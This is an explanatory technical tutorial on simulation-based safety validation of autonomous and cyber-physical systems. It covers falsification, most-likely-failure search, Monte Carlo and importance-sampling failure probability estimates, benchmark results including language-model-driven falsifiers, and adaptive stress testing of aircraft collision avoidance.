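# Finding failures and estimating their probability: falsification, adaptive stress testing and failure probability estimation

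## Three questions to ask of a simulated system

Safety validation checks that an autonomous system, such as a self-driving truck or an aircraft's collision-avoidance software, operates safely in its intended environment. Much of this work takes place in simulation because real-world trials of dangerous situations put people at risk, and a mature system may fail so rarely that months of ordinary operation reveal no failures. Formal verification can prove mathematically that a system meets its requirements under every possible input, but it needs an explicit model of the system's internals and is often intractable for large neural networks and complicated software. Engineers therefore run the system many times in a simulator, vary the conditions and look for failures.

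Testers can ask whether a simulated system can fail, which failure is most likely, and how often it will fail. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formally defines these three questions. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) restates the definitions almost unchanged for collision avoidance at sea.

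### The parts of a test

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial self-driving truck's planner, the software that chooses its path and speed. In the simulation, a car cuts into the truck's lane on a highway. At each time step, the testers add a random error to the car's position before the planner receives it. A run counts as a failure if the truck hits the car.

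The planner is the *system under test*, meaning the controller, software or model whose failures the testers are looking for. The road, the physics and the other car make up its environment. The position errors are *disturbances*, which are inputs from the environment that the tester can vary. Other examples are gusts of wind, the actions of other drivers and, in the ship study by Sitorus and colleagues, the routes of the other vessels. A single run takes a sequence of disturbances, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$, and the simulator turns it into a sequence of states, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. Either sequence is called a *trajectory*.

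The requirement, written $\psi$, is a statement about the states, for instance that the truck never touches another vehicle. A failure is any run whose states violate it. Corso and colleagues consider only requirements that some bad event never happens, because one recorded run is enough to show a violation. A finite recording cannot show a violation of the requirement that the truck eventually arrives, since the truck could still arrive after the recording ends.

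Testers treat the system as a *black box* when they choose $\mathbf{x}$ and observe the run without reasoning about what goes on inside. Sometimes they have to, because the internals are unknown or too complex to analyse. Sitorus and colleagues add that a supplier may provide only compiled code to protect its intellectual property. Warner's group tested planning software this way, leaving it unmodified and exchanging messages with it from outside. The approach works on almost any system that runs in a simulator, but it does not provide the guarantee that a proof would.

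We also need a *disturbance model* $p(\mathbf{x})$, a probability density that describes how likely each disturbance trajectory is in operation. Engineers build it from data or expert judgement, and any claim about likelihood can only be as accurate as this model. Warner and colleagues assumed Gaussian noise centred on zero, with a spread that grows with the distance to the car, rather than measuring a real sensor. They treated this as the worst noise that a sensor specification would permit, so a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests. A different disturbance model would change the likelihood of each trajectory and the overall chance of a collision, but not which trajectories end in a collision.

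### What each task returns

*Falsification* is the search for any trajectory that violates the requirement:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

Falsification returns a disturbance trajectory that an engineer can replay, inspect and use to fix the fault, so it is well suited to debugging. Search programs usually follow a score for how close a run came to a violation. When the requirement is a formula in temporal logic, this score is called *robustness*, and a value below zero means that the run violated the requirement. The definition of falsification does not include $p(\mathbf{x})$, so a falsifier may return a sequence of sensor errors so extreme that no truck will ever meet it. If the search finds no violation, that does not prove the system is correct.

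*Most-likely-failure analysis* adds the disturbance model:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

This also returns a trajectory, along with its probability density, which a team can use to rank scenarios and work on the most likely ones first. *Adaptive stress testing* (AST) is a family of methods for this task. They usually build the trajectory step by step with tree search or reinforcement learning, and reward likely disturbances along the way.

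The formula specifies the most likely failure, but a search returns only the most likely one it found. Warner and colleagues compared AST with diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce failures in proportion to their likelihood. The collisions AST found had an average log-density of about −2,870, compared with about −1,491 for the other method, and a higher number means a more likely trajectory. These are averages, and the simulator limited how long either method could train. Still, the gap is so wide that it would be rash to assume a typical AST collision from that experiment is the most likely failure.

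*Failure probability estimation* asks for the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model ends in failure:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals one if the run fails and zero otherwise, so its average over the disturbance model is the failure probability. Corso and colleagues connect this probability with acceptance and certification, where a company or a regulator compares it with a threshold. They point out that for many machines nobody can design a system that never violates its requirement, so knowing that some failure exists helps very little in deciding whether to accept such a machine.

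Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) note in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that a failure probability gives no information on why the failure occurs. An engineer who knows only that the truck collides once in a million runs does not know what to repair.

The failure probability is the integral of the density over all failing trajectories, so it can't be calculated from the most likely failure alone either. When disturbances are continuous, any single trajectory has probability zero, however high its density. Two planners could have the same most likely failure but different failure probabilities, because one fails on a far larger set of similar trajectories.

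### Counting failures, and what it costs

The simplest estimator is *crude Monte Carlo*. Draw $N$ independent trajectories from the disturbance model, run the simulator on each and report the share that fail. On average this share equals $P_{\text{fail}}$. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, give its variance as $P_{\text{fail}}(1-P_{\text{fail}})/N$. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and dividing that by $P_{\text{fail}}$ gives the *relative error*:

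$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{1-P_{\text{fail}}}{N\,P_{\text{fail}}}}.$$

This formula does not include the number of time steps or the shape of the set of failing trajectories. Beck and Zuev consider this the method's main strength, because the error is the same whether failures lie in one compact region or in many scattered ones.

The weakness is the $P_{\text{fail}}$ under the fraction bar. When failures are rare, $\delta$ is close to $1/\sqrt{N P_{\text{fail}}}$, and $N P_{\text{fail}}$ is simply the number of failures that the tester expects to see. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 observed failures. If the system fails once in a million runs, 100 failures take

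$$N \approx \frac{1}{P_{\text{fail}}\,\delta^2} = \frac{1}{10^{-6} \times 0.01} = 10^8$$

runs, or 100 million. Monteiro and colleagues state the same cost as a rule of thumb: for a probability near $10^{-r}$, a 10% error needs $10^{r+2}$ samples.

In the truck study, 2,000 Monte Carlo runs took a little over 26 hours, or about 47 seconds each. At that pace, 100 million runs would take about 150 years. Running them on many cloud machines, at the 1.20 dollars an hour per machine that Warner and colleagues quote, would cost around 1.6 million dollars for one scenario and one version of the software. Measuring the failure rate of a bad driver takes far fewer runs. The same group also tested the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple textbook formula for following traffic, which failed in 40.1% of Monte Carlo runs. At that rate, 150 runs are enough for a 10% error.

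### When nothing fails

The commercial planner had no collisions in its 2,000 Monte Carlo runs. The crude estimate is then zero, and the error formula is of no help, because putting the estimate in place of $P_{\text{fail}}$ means dividing by zero. Yet 2,000 clean runs do carry information. If the true failure probability is $P_{\text{fail}}$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent runs is $(1-P_{\text{fail}})^N$. Set this equal to 5% and solve, and the answer is very nearly

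$$P_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{3}{N}$$

with 95% confidence, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. A system with a failure rate above $3/N$ would pass $N$ runs without a failure less than 5% of the time. Medicine uses the same rule. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure, for series of more than 30 patients.

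For the truck planner, the bound is 3 in 2,000, or 0.15%. The true rate could still be one collision in a thousand such manoeuvres or one in a billion. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million runs without a collision. Corso and colleagues give a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality, but it works poorly for rare failures. For 2,000 runs without a collision, it gives a limit of about 3%, twenty times looser, because it ignores how little the outcomes vary when almost every run succeeds.

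This reasoning holds only if the runs are independent draws from the disturbance model. In the same truck study, a trained AST policy produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. This is consistent with the bound of 0.15% because the policy was trained to select disturbances that cause collisions. The 94.6% is a *find rate*, the share of searches that end in a failure, and it depends on the search as much as on the system. While tuning AST, Warner and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of the algorithm's learning steps, from 0.0003 to 0.001. The failure rate fell from 96% to 3%, although the planner and the noise model had not changed.

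The same condition limits what a tester can conclude when an adaptive search finds no failures. An overview of these methods from the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how confident anyone can be that a system is safe when no failure has been found. For crude Monte Carlo, the $3/N$ rule answers this question. No comparable formula applies to a thousand unsuccessful attempts by a reinforcement learner, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones and none is drawn from the disturbance model.

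### Drawing from the wrong distribution on purpose

*Importance sampling* does allow a tester to cause failures deliberately and still obtain a probability. The tester draws trajectories from a *proposal distribution* $q(\mathbf{x})$, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change. One line of algebra justifies it:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\,\frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\right].$$

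The ratio $p(\mathbf{x})/q(\mathbf{x})$ is the *weight* of a run. If the proposal produces some trajectory a thousand times as often as the disturbance model would, a failure on that trajectory counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

In a toy example, a system fails exactly when one sensor glitch occurs, and the glitch has a probability of one in a million. The tester instead simulates the glitch with probability 0.5. Each failure then has a weight of $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two in a million, and about half the runs fail, so the estimate averages one in a million, the true failure probability. Its relative error is $1/\sqrt{N}$, so 100 runs give the 10% precision that required 100 million runs with crude Monte Carlo.

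The toy case also shows how the method can go wrong. Suppose there is a second, independent glitch, equally rare and equally fatal, that the tester does not know about and leaves at its natural rate. The true failure probability is now about two in a million. Almost every batch of 100 runs will still give an estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10% and nothing in the results to show that a glitch was missed. Roughly one batch in 20,000 will contain a run with the second glitch but not the first. That run has a weight of about 2, which raises the batch's estimate to around 2%. The estimator is correct when averaged over endless repetitions, but that does not help a tester who can run only one batch. If the proposal ruled out the second glitch altogether, even the average would be wrong, because the identity requires $q(\mathbf{x}) > 0$ wherever a failing trajectory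 has $p(\mathbf{x}) > 0$.

Everything thus depends on the proposal, and theory supplies the ideal one. It is the *failure distribution*, the disturbance model restricted to failing trajectories and rescaled so that its total probability is one:

$$q^*(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\,p(\mathbf{x})}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

Under this proposal, every run fails and every weight equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single draw would give the exact answer, as Beck and Zuev remark. A tester can compute the numerator for any given trajectory with one run of the simulator, but the denominator is $P_{\text{fail}}$ itself, the probability the tester is trying to estimate. In practice, testers therefore look for a proposal close to $q^*$, for example by centring it on the most likely failure. Beck and Zuev warn that a good proposal is hard to construct when the disturbances have many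 dimensions, and a run with hundreds of time steps has at least one dimension for each step.

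## A car transmission benchmark: searching for any violation

Much of the research on falsification uses the same test case, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The model runs in Simulink, a program for simulating machines and their controllers. A tester sets the throttle pedal between 0 and 100 and the brake pedal between 0 and 325 over time, and the simulator returns the car's speed, engine speed and gear. The car and its gear controller are the system under test, and the pedal positions are the disturbances. The benchmark fixes the range of each pedal but has no disturbance model, so it doesn't specify how likely a driver is to use any part of that range.

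One requirement, AT1, is that the speed never exceeds 120 during the first 20 seconds. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses it as a worked example. Two of the paper's inputs show how a requirement becomes a score that can guide a search.

### From a requirement to a score

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its smallest statements compare a quantity with a threshold at one moment, such as "the speed is at most 120 now". "Not" and "and" combine these statements, and temporal operators extend them over an interval. $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every moment between $a$ and $b$, and $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ means that it holds at some moment in between. AT1 is then

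$$\varphi_{\text{AT1}} = \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(\text{speed} \le 120).$$

A true-or-false verdict gives a search nothing to follow, since a run that peaks at 119 and a run that peaks at 40 both pass. Robustness replaces the verdict with a margin. For a formula $\varphi$, a trajectory $\mathbf{s}$ and a time $t$, these rules build it up from the smallest statements:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\rho(h(\mathbf{s}) \ge 0,\ \mathbf{s},\ t) &= h(\mathbf{s}(t)) \\
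\rho(\neg\varphi,\ \mathbf{s},\ t) &= -\rho(\varphi,\ \mathbf{s},\ t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2,\ \mathbf{s},\ t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1,\ \mathbf{s},\ t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,\ \mathbf{s},\ t)\big) \\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ \mathbf{s},\ t) &= \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\ \mathbf{s},\ t') \\
\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi,\ \mathbf{s},\ t) &= \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi,\ \mathbf{s},\ t')
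\end{aligned}
$$

An "and" is only as robust as its weaker half, and "always" is only as robust as its worst moment. For AT1, the margin at one moment is $h = 120 - \text{speed}$, and the rule for $\mathbf{G}$ takes the smallest such margin in the window:

$$\rho(\varphi_{\text{AT1}}, \mathbf{s}, 0) = 120 - \max_{t \in [0,20]} \text{speed}(t).$$

The simulation lasts 50 seconds. An input $\mathbf{x}$ is a list of ten numbers, seven for the throttle at evenly spaced times and three for the brake, and a smooth curve runs through each set. The first published input sets the throttle to 100 at the first three points (0, about 8 and about 17 seconds) and to zero at the rest, with no braking. The speed peaks at 119.6 inside the window, which gives a robustness of +0.42. The car passes 120 shortly after the window ends, which AT1 allows. The second input keeps the throttle at 100 throughout. The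 car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, which violates AT1 with a robustness of −0.21.

The second input presumably makes the car accelerate almost as hard as it can, yet it breaks the limit by only 0.21. The violating inputs must therefore lie in a very small corner of the ten-dimensional box of possible inputs, where the throttle is almost fully pressed and the brake almost fully released.

Other requirements have more structure. AT6b is that *if* the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the speed stays below 50 for the first 8 seconds. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", and "or" takes the larger of two margins, so

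$$\rho(\varphi_{\text{AT6b}}, \mathbf{s}, 0) = \max\Big(\max_{[0,30]} \text{rpm} - 3000,\ \ 50 - \max_{[0,8]} \text{speed}\Big).$$

Both terms must be negative for a violation, so the car must gain speed quickly while the engine turns slowly. Flooring the throttle will not produce that combination.

### The search loop

S-TaLiRo and Breach, two Matlab tools published in 2011 and 2010, search for violations by driving this score down. Several later falsifiers build on one or the other, and the basic loop is the same:

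1. Describe the input signals with a short list of numbers, such as the ten pedal values above.
2. Turn the list into continuous signals and run the simulator.
3. Compute the robustness of the resulting trajectory.
4. If it is below zero, stop and return the input. Otherwise an optimiser uses the scores so far to propose another list.

Formally, the optimiser minimises $\rho(\varphi, f(\mathbf{x}), 0)$ over $\mathbf{x}$, but the lowest possible value isn't needed, because any negative one is a counterexample.

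The minimisation is hard because the simulator supplies no gradient, each evaluation requires a full simulation, and the minima and maxima put kinks in the score. For AT1, the score depends only on the fastest moment in the window, so changing the last two throttle values, at about 42 and 50 seconds, has no effect. Requirements about gears are harder still. A gear is a whole number, so the robustness can stay at one level (Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give 0.5 as an example) over a wide range of inputs, with no slope towards a violation.

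The score for AT6b is a problem because it compares two margins on different scales. If the engine peaks at 3,400 and the speed at 45, the margins are 400 and 5, and the score is the larger of the two, 400. The search could then raise the car's speed to just under 50 without changing the score.

### How different tools choose the next input

The tools differ mainly in the fourth step of the loop. Some build a *surrogate*, a fast approximation of the simulator, and look for violations there first. FReaK fits a linear model to the simulations so far, computes which states that model can reach, and solves for the least robust trajectory through those states. It then tries the corresponding input on the real simulator. If there is no violation, FReaK uses the new run to improve the surrogate and repeats the process. ARIsTEO does something similar for models where one simulation takes hours, and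 FlexiFal uses a decision tree as its surrogate.

ForeSee applies tree search to the requirement itself. It picks one part of the formula to score by its margin and treats the rest as simply true or false, so it never has to compare engine speed and car speed on one scale. A numerical optimiser then works on the chosen part. CRLFal, a newer tool, trains a reinforcement learner to choose the pedal positions step by step.

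LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues introduced in September 2026, replaces the optimiser with a language model. The prompt contains the formula, the names and ranges of the pedals, and the ten most recent inputs with their scores. It also contains the output signal at a few times and the *critical time*, the moment that determined the score. For the near miss on AT1, the critical time was 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The model replies with ten numbers, and the simulator runs them.

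On AT1 the search usually ends at once. In one trace, the open model gpt-oss-20b reasoned that breaking a speed limit takes high throttle and low brake, then proposed throttle 100 and brake 0 throughout. When the prompt listed the ten numbers by index only, OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten. When the prompt included the pedal names and the formula, it needed 1.4 on average and succeeded every time. The transmission benchmark has been public for about a decade, so some of this success may come from recall of training data rather than reasoning about cars, and the comparison can't separate the two.

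A hint about the pedals is not enough by itself to find a violation. ATheNA lets engineers add their own score to the robustness, and for AT1 that score favoured keeping the throttle high for 17 seconds and the brake low for 25. This is nearly the same advice that gpt-oss-20b generated, yet ATheNA found no violation of AT1 in ten runs. Its optimiser, simulated annealing, moves about the box in random steps. A plausible explanation is that it can approach the violating corner for a long time without entering it, whereas a language model chooses round numbers and starts in that corner.

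### The annual competition

Teams enter their falsifiers each year in ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition between tools for verifying systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) give the rules and results of the last two editions. Each team runs its tool ten times per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The reports give the number of runs that found a violation and, for those runs only, the mean and median number of simulations needed.

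Teams also submit the violating inputs, and a separate checker replays them. The checker could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results, because FalCAuN samples the signals only at discrete times and ignores some of what happens in between.

Each requirement has up to two input formats. In the first, teams choose the shape of the input signals. In the second, the format is fixed. For the transmission, this means the pedals hold constant values that may jump at most once every five seconds.

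In 2025, with free input shapes, FReaK violated AT1 in all ten runs after 4.8 simulations on average. FalCAuN also succeeded in every run but needed an average of 448 simulations, and ForeSee succeeded in five runs. ARIsTEO, ATheNA and the Bayesian optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, never found a violation. FReaK also had the best result on most other requirements.

FReaK did not enter in 2026, but two new tools, CRLFal and GLLMPro, did. CRLFal violated AT1 in all ten runs, after 30.7 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5 to propose inputs, needed only one simulation in every run. On AT6b in the fixed format, CRLFal found a violation in all ten runs and needed 53.3 simulations on average, while GLLMPro succeeded in nine runs and needed 316.7. ARIsTEO succeeded in only four runs on that requirement, while plain random sampling succeeded in all ten. The organisers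 named no winner in either year because every tool had weaknesses and some teams tuned theirs for each requirement.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier, which was not an entrant, on 21 requirements from the 2025 competition. They used the free input shapes and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, and compared the tool with the best 2025 entry on each requirement. They ranked tools by the number of successful runs and then by the mean number of simulations. LLM-Falsifier came first on 14 of the 21, including two ties, even though its developers capped each run at 100 simulations instead of 1,500 because of API costs.

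On six requirements, it found a violation with the first simulation in every run, which the paper calls nearly impossible for a purely numerical method. That seems too strong, because FReaK also averaged one simulation on one of the six, a requirement about an F-16 fighter jet. On another, about a controller for a levitating magnet, gpt-5-nano found a violation on its first simulation in all ten runs without seeing any names or the formula. Some of these violations are probably easy to reach from any simple starting input.

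Running fewer simulations does not necessarily save time or money. With gpt-5-mini, one iteration on the transmission took 82 seconds on average, so the method makes most sense when each simulation is slow or expensive.

### Search effort beside random sampling

Uniform random sampling draws every input independently from the permitted box and ignores the scores. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues include this method as a baseline in their comparison. Each cell below gives the number of successful runs out of ten, then the mean number of simulations in those runs. The figure for FReaK on CC5 comes from the 2025 competition report.

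| Requirement | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier | Uniform random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 10; 4.8 | 10; 1.0 | 0; none |
| AT2 (engine speed limit) | 10; 2.1 | 10; 1.0 | 10; 7.6 |
| AT51 (stay in first gear) | 10; 8.7 | 0; none | 1; 923.0 |
| AT54 (stay in fourth gear) | 10; 2.4 | 0; none | 3; 932.0 |
| AT6b (slow engine, limited speed) | 10; 6.2 | 10; 4.7 | 10; 251.3 |
| NN (magnet position) | 10; 2.0 | 1; 97.0 | 10; 38.6 |
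| CC5 (five cars in a line) | 10; 48.2 | 10; 17.1 | 10; 28.5 |

How much a sophisticated search helps varies widely between requirements. On AT2, FReaK needs 2.1 simulations and random sampling needs 7.6, a saving of five or six. On AT6b, FReaK saves about 245. On CC5, random sampling beat every 2025 entrant, and on the magnet requirement it did far better than LLM-Falsifier.

The random column, unlike the others, also allows an estimate of how common violations are. If a share $V$ of the box violates a requirement, independent uniform draws take $1/V$ simulations on average to hit a violation. The random results therefore suggest that about 13% of inputs violate AT2 and about 0.4% violate AT6b, a 33-fold difference. FReaK takes 2.1 and 6.2 simulations on the same requirements, only a threefold difference, so readers cannot infer from its results how much rarer AT6b violations are.

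Even for random sampling, this conversion works only when every run succeeds. For AT54, the three successful runs averaged 932 simulations, which suggests that about 0.11% of draws are violations. But seven other runs found none. If each used its full 1,500 simulations, there were three violations in roughly 13,300 draws, or 0.02%. Leaving out the unsuccessful runs makes violations look almost five times as common as they are.

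For AT1, random sampling found nothing in any run. Ten full runs make 15,000 independent draws, so the $3/N$ rule for runs without a failure gives

$$V_{\text{AT1}} \le \frac{3}{15{,}000} = 0.0002$$

with 95% confidence. At most about 0.02% of the box violates AT1, which fits the picture of a tiny corner. FReaK finds that corner in 4.8 simulations all the same. The bound applies only to the input shapes that the random baseline used, and since teams could choose their own, FReaK may have searched a somewhat different box.

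More importantly, uniformly random pedal positions don't resemble real driving. The brake is half down on average, usually with the throttle down as well, which drivers rarely do. A driver who floors the throttle to join a motorway may violate AT1 on the first attempt. The rate in real traffic could be far above or far below 0.02%, and we can't tell which from random sampling of the box.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

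AT51 requires the transmission to stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds whenever it shifts into that gear. LLM-Falsifier found no violation in ten runs of 100 simulations each. FReaK found a violation in every run, after 8.7 simulations on average, so LLM-Falsifier missed violations that do exist.

Putting $N = 1{,}000$ into the $3/N$ rule would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the probability of violating AT51. The random baseline suggests that this bound is true, but the rule doesn't justify it here because it requires independent draws, and LLM-Falsifier could have run all 1,000 simulations in one part of the box. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the failure to find a violation to the flat score that gear requirements produce, and suggest telling the language model how engine speed determines the gear.

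Like LLM-Falsifier, 1,000 random draws would probably have missed. The random baseline found a violation of AT51 once in about 14,400 draws. Based on that single success, the chance that 1,000 draws all miss is around 93%.

The find rate also depends on the searcher. With high reasoning effort, gpt-5-mini found no violation of AT54 in ten runs, while the smaller gpt-oss-20b, with low effort, found one in one of its ten runs, after four simulations. A team that had tried only the stronger model could have wrongly concluded that the transmission satisfies AT54.

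For some requirements, nobody knows whether a violation exists. One example is SB2, which belongs to a set of synthetic benchmarks that a program generated for the 2025 competition. No entrant found a violation that year or the next. More unsuccessful searches of the same kind will not show whether violations are absent or just very hard to find.

### Bounding the violating share of the box

One optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo is meant to say something useful even when the search finds nothing. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, describe an algorithm that maps where in the box the violations lie and estimates how much of the box they fill. The quantity it estimates is the *falsification volume*,

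$$V = \frac{\text{volume of } \{\mathbf{x} \in S : \rho(\mathbf{x}) < 0\}}{\text{volume of } S},$$

where $S$ is the box of permitted inputs and $\rho(\mathbf{x})$ is the robustness of the run that $\mathbf{x}$ produces.

Part-X begins with the whole box. It simulates a spread of inputs and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the robustness of untested inputs, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then adds simulations where the model predicts low robustness. Part-X labels the region as satisfying the requirement if even the lowest plausible robustness in it is above zero, and as violating the requirement if even the highest is below zero. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and repeats the procedure on each half with a separate model. It still runs some simulations in labeled regions and removes a label if new results contradict it. It stops cutting when the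 budget runs out, every region has a label, or the pieces are too small to divide.

Separate models help because robustness can jump between neighbouring inputs, which a single smooth model handles badly. They also let Part-X find violations in several disconnected parts of the box.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The three inputs are the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw, and the requirement is that its altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds. With the aircraft starting at 2,300 feet and at most 5,000 simulations per repetition, Part-X found a crash in all 50 repetitions and estimated that 0.0687% of the input region leads to one. Uniform sampling with 250,000 draws gave 0.0679%.

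The results are more interesting near the height at which crashes stop. From 2,338.4 feet, Part-X found a crash in 4 of the 50 repetitions and random sampling found none. From 2,338.5 feet, neither found any, and Part-X's closest run cleared the ground by 0.06 feet. Part-X still estimated a falsification volume of about three in a million, with a confidence interval from zero to about nine in a million. The engineer therefore learns how much of the box could still be dangerous and which regions to sample next, whereas an ordinary falsifier would have reported only that it found nothing.

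Part-X's guarantees depend on assumptions about the Gaussian processes, such as that their settings are known and that the first model of each region passes a check against held-out data. With three inputs, the estimates agreed well with random sampling. In the competition, where the inputs have more dimensions, some of the estimates can't be right. The 2025 and 2026 reports contain the same table of Part-X intervals, and Khandait and colleagues decline to analyse it in depth.

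For AT2 with free input shapes, Part-X's interval is 9.5% to 18%, which is consistent with the 13% that random sampling suggests. For AT6b in the fixed format, the interval is 3.4% to 19.7%. If that were correct, random sampling would need about 30 draws or fewer on average to find a violation, but it needed 472. For AT52, the second-gear version of AT51, Part-X found violations in all ten fixed-format runs, yet both ends of its interval are zero. This can happen because Part-X calculates the volume from its fitted models rather than by counting violations. On AT51 with free shapes, Part-X found no violations and again gave an interval of zero to zero, although FReaK finds a violation every time.

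On AT1, Part-X found a violation in every run, after 35 simulations on average, and put the volume between zero and 0.07%. The random baseline found no violation, yet its bound of 0.02% is tighter and needs only independent draws. Pedrielli and colleagues name higher dimensions as a subject for further work.

Even a perfect estimate of $V$ would equal $P_{\text{fail}}$ only if the disturbance model were uniform over the box, although Pedrielli and colleagues describe the volume as a probability of falsification. In the F-16 study, every input in the box has the aircraft pointing almost straight down. The figure of 0.0687% describes what happens from such a dive at 2,300 feet and doesn't account for how often pilots get into one. Adding an equally large region of harmless attitudes to the box would have halved $V$ with no change to the aircraft or its software.

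The format of the inputs matters just as much. With free signal shapes, random sampling found a violation of AT51 in one run out of ten. When the pedal inputs held constant values and then jumped, it found one in all ten runs, after 20.5 simulations on average. By this measure, the rate of violations rose from about one input in 14,400 to about one in 20 for the same gearbox and requirement.

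## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns the pilots when another aircraft is on course to hit them. TCAS has a very good safety record, but it would produce too many unnecessary alerts in busier airspace, so the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to create a successor called ACAS X. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing* how they tested prototypes of ACAS X during its development. In September 2018 RTCA, an aviation standards body, accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS.

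The transmission benchmark had no disturbance model, so a falsifier could only check whether a violation existed. For aircraft, researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had already built a statistical model of how pilots fly, using radar data from all of US airspace. Such a model makes it possible to search for the most likely failure.

### The encounter

When ACAS X predicts a conflict, usually 20 to 40 seconds ahead, it issues an advisory with a vertical speed for the pilot to fly, such as a climb at 1,500 feet per minute. It can later strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute or reverse its direction. The version that Lee's group tested never advises a turn. Aircraft with the system also exchange messages so that two of them don't both climb or both descend.

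The failure is a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. In the simulator, every aircraft has ACAS X and perfect sensors. Pilots always obey advisories, after a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for each later one. The disturbances are the pilots' choices of acceleration, turn rate and vertical speed, which the simulator draws at random once per second. During an advisory, the pilot's vertical speed follows the instruction, but acceleration and turn rate remain random.

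Finding just any failure is of little use here, because a sufficiently reckless pilot can nearly always cause one. Suppose the warning comes 20 seconds before a possible collision. After the five-second delay, the pilot has 15 seconds to climb at 25 feet per second, which gains at most 375 feet. Another pilot diving at 80 feet per second loses 400 feet during the delay alone. ACAS X could guard against such dives by alerting earlier, but it would then interrupt many more harmless flights, which is the problem it was meant to solve. To decide whether earlier alerts are worth the extra interruptions, its designers need to know which dangerous encounters are plausible.

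### A reward that includes likelihood

If $s_t$ is the simulator's state when it draws the disturbance $x_t$, the objective of adaptive stress testing is

$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} \ \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in a failure.}$$

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning problem. A learning program plays the adversary, chooses the disturbances step by step and receives a reward after each step:

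$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

The bonus $R_E$ is zero or positive. The *miss distance* $d$ is the distance between the two aircraft at their closest point, and it plays the same role as robustness in falsification. The logarithms turn the product into a sum, which suits reinforcement learning because that method maximises a sum of rewards. Unusual disturbances have a low density and therefore receive a larger penalty.

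Over a whole run, the rewards add up to

$$G(\mathbf{x}) = \begin{cases} \log p(\mathbf{x}) + R_E & \text{if the run fails} \\ \log p(\mathbf{x}) - d(\mathbf{x}) & \text{if it does not.} \end{cases}$$

### When the highest reward is the most likely failure

Every failing run gets the same bonus, however close the aircraft come. Among failing runs, the highest total therefore does belong to the most likely one. But failing runs also compete with safe ones, and the best failing run wins only if

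$$R_E \;>\; \max_{\mathbf{x}\ \text{safe}} \big[\log p(\mathbf{x}) - d(\mathbf{x})\big] \;-\; \max_{\mathbf{x}\ \text{fails}} \log p(\mathbf{x}).$$

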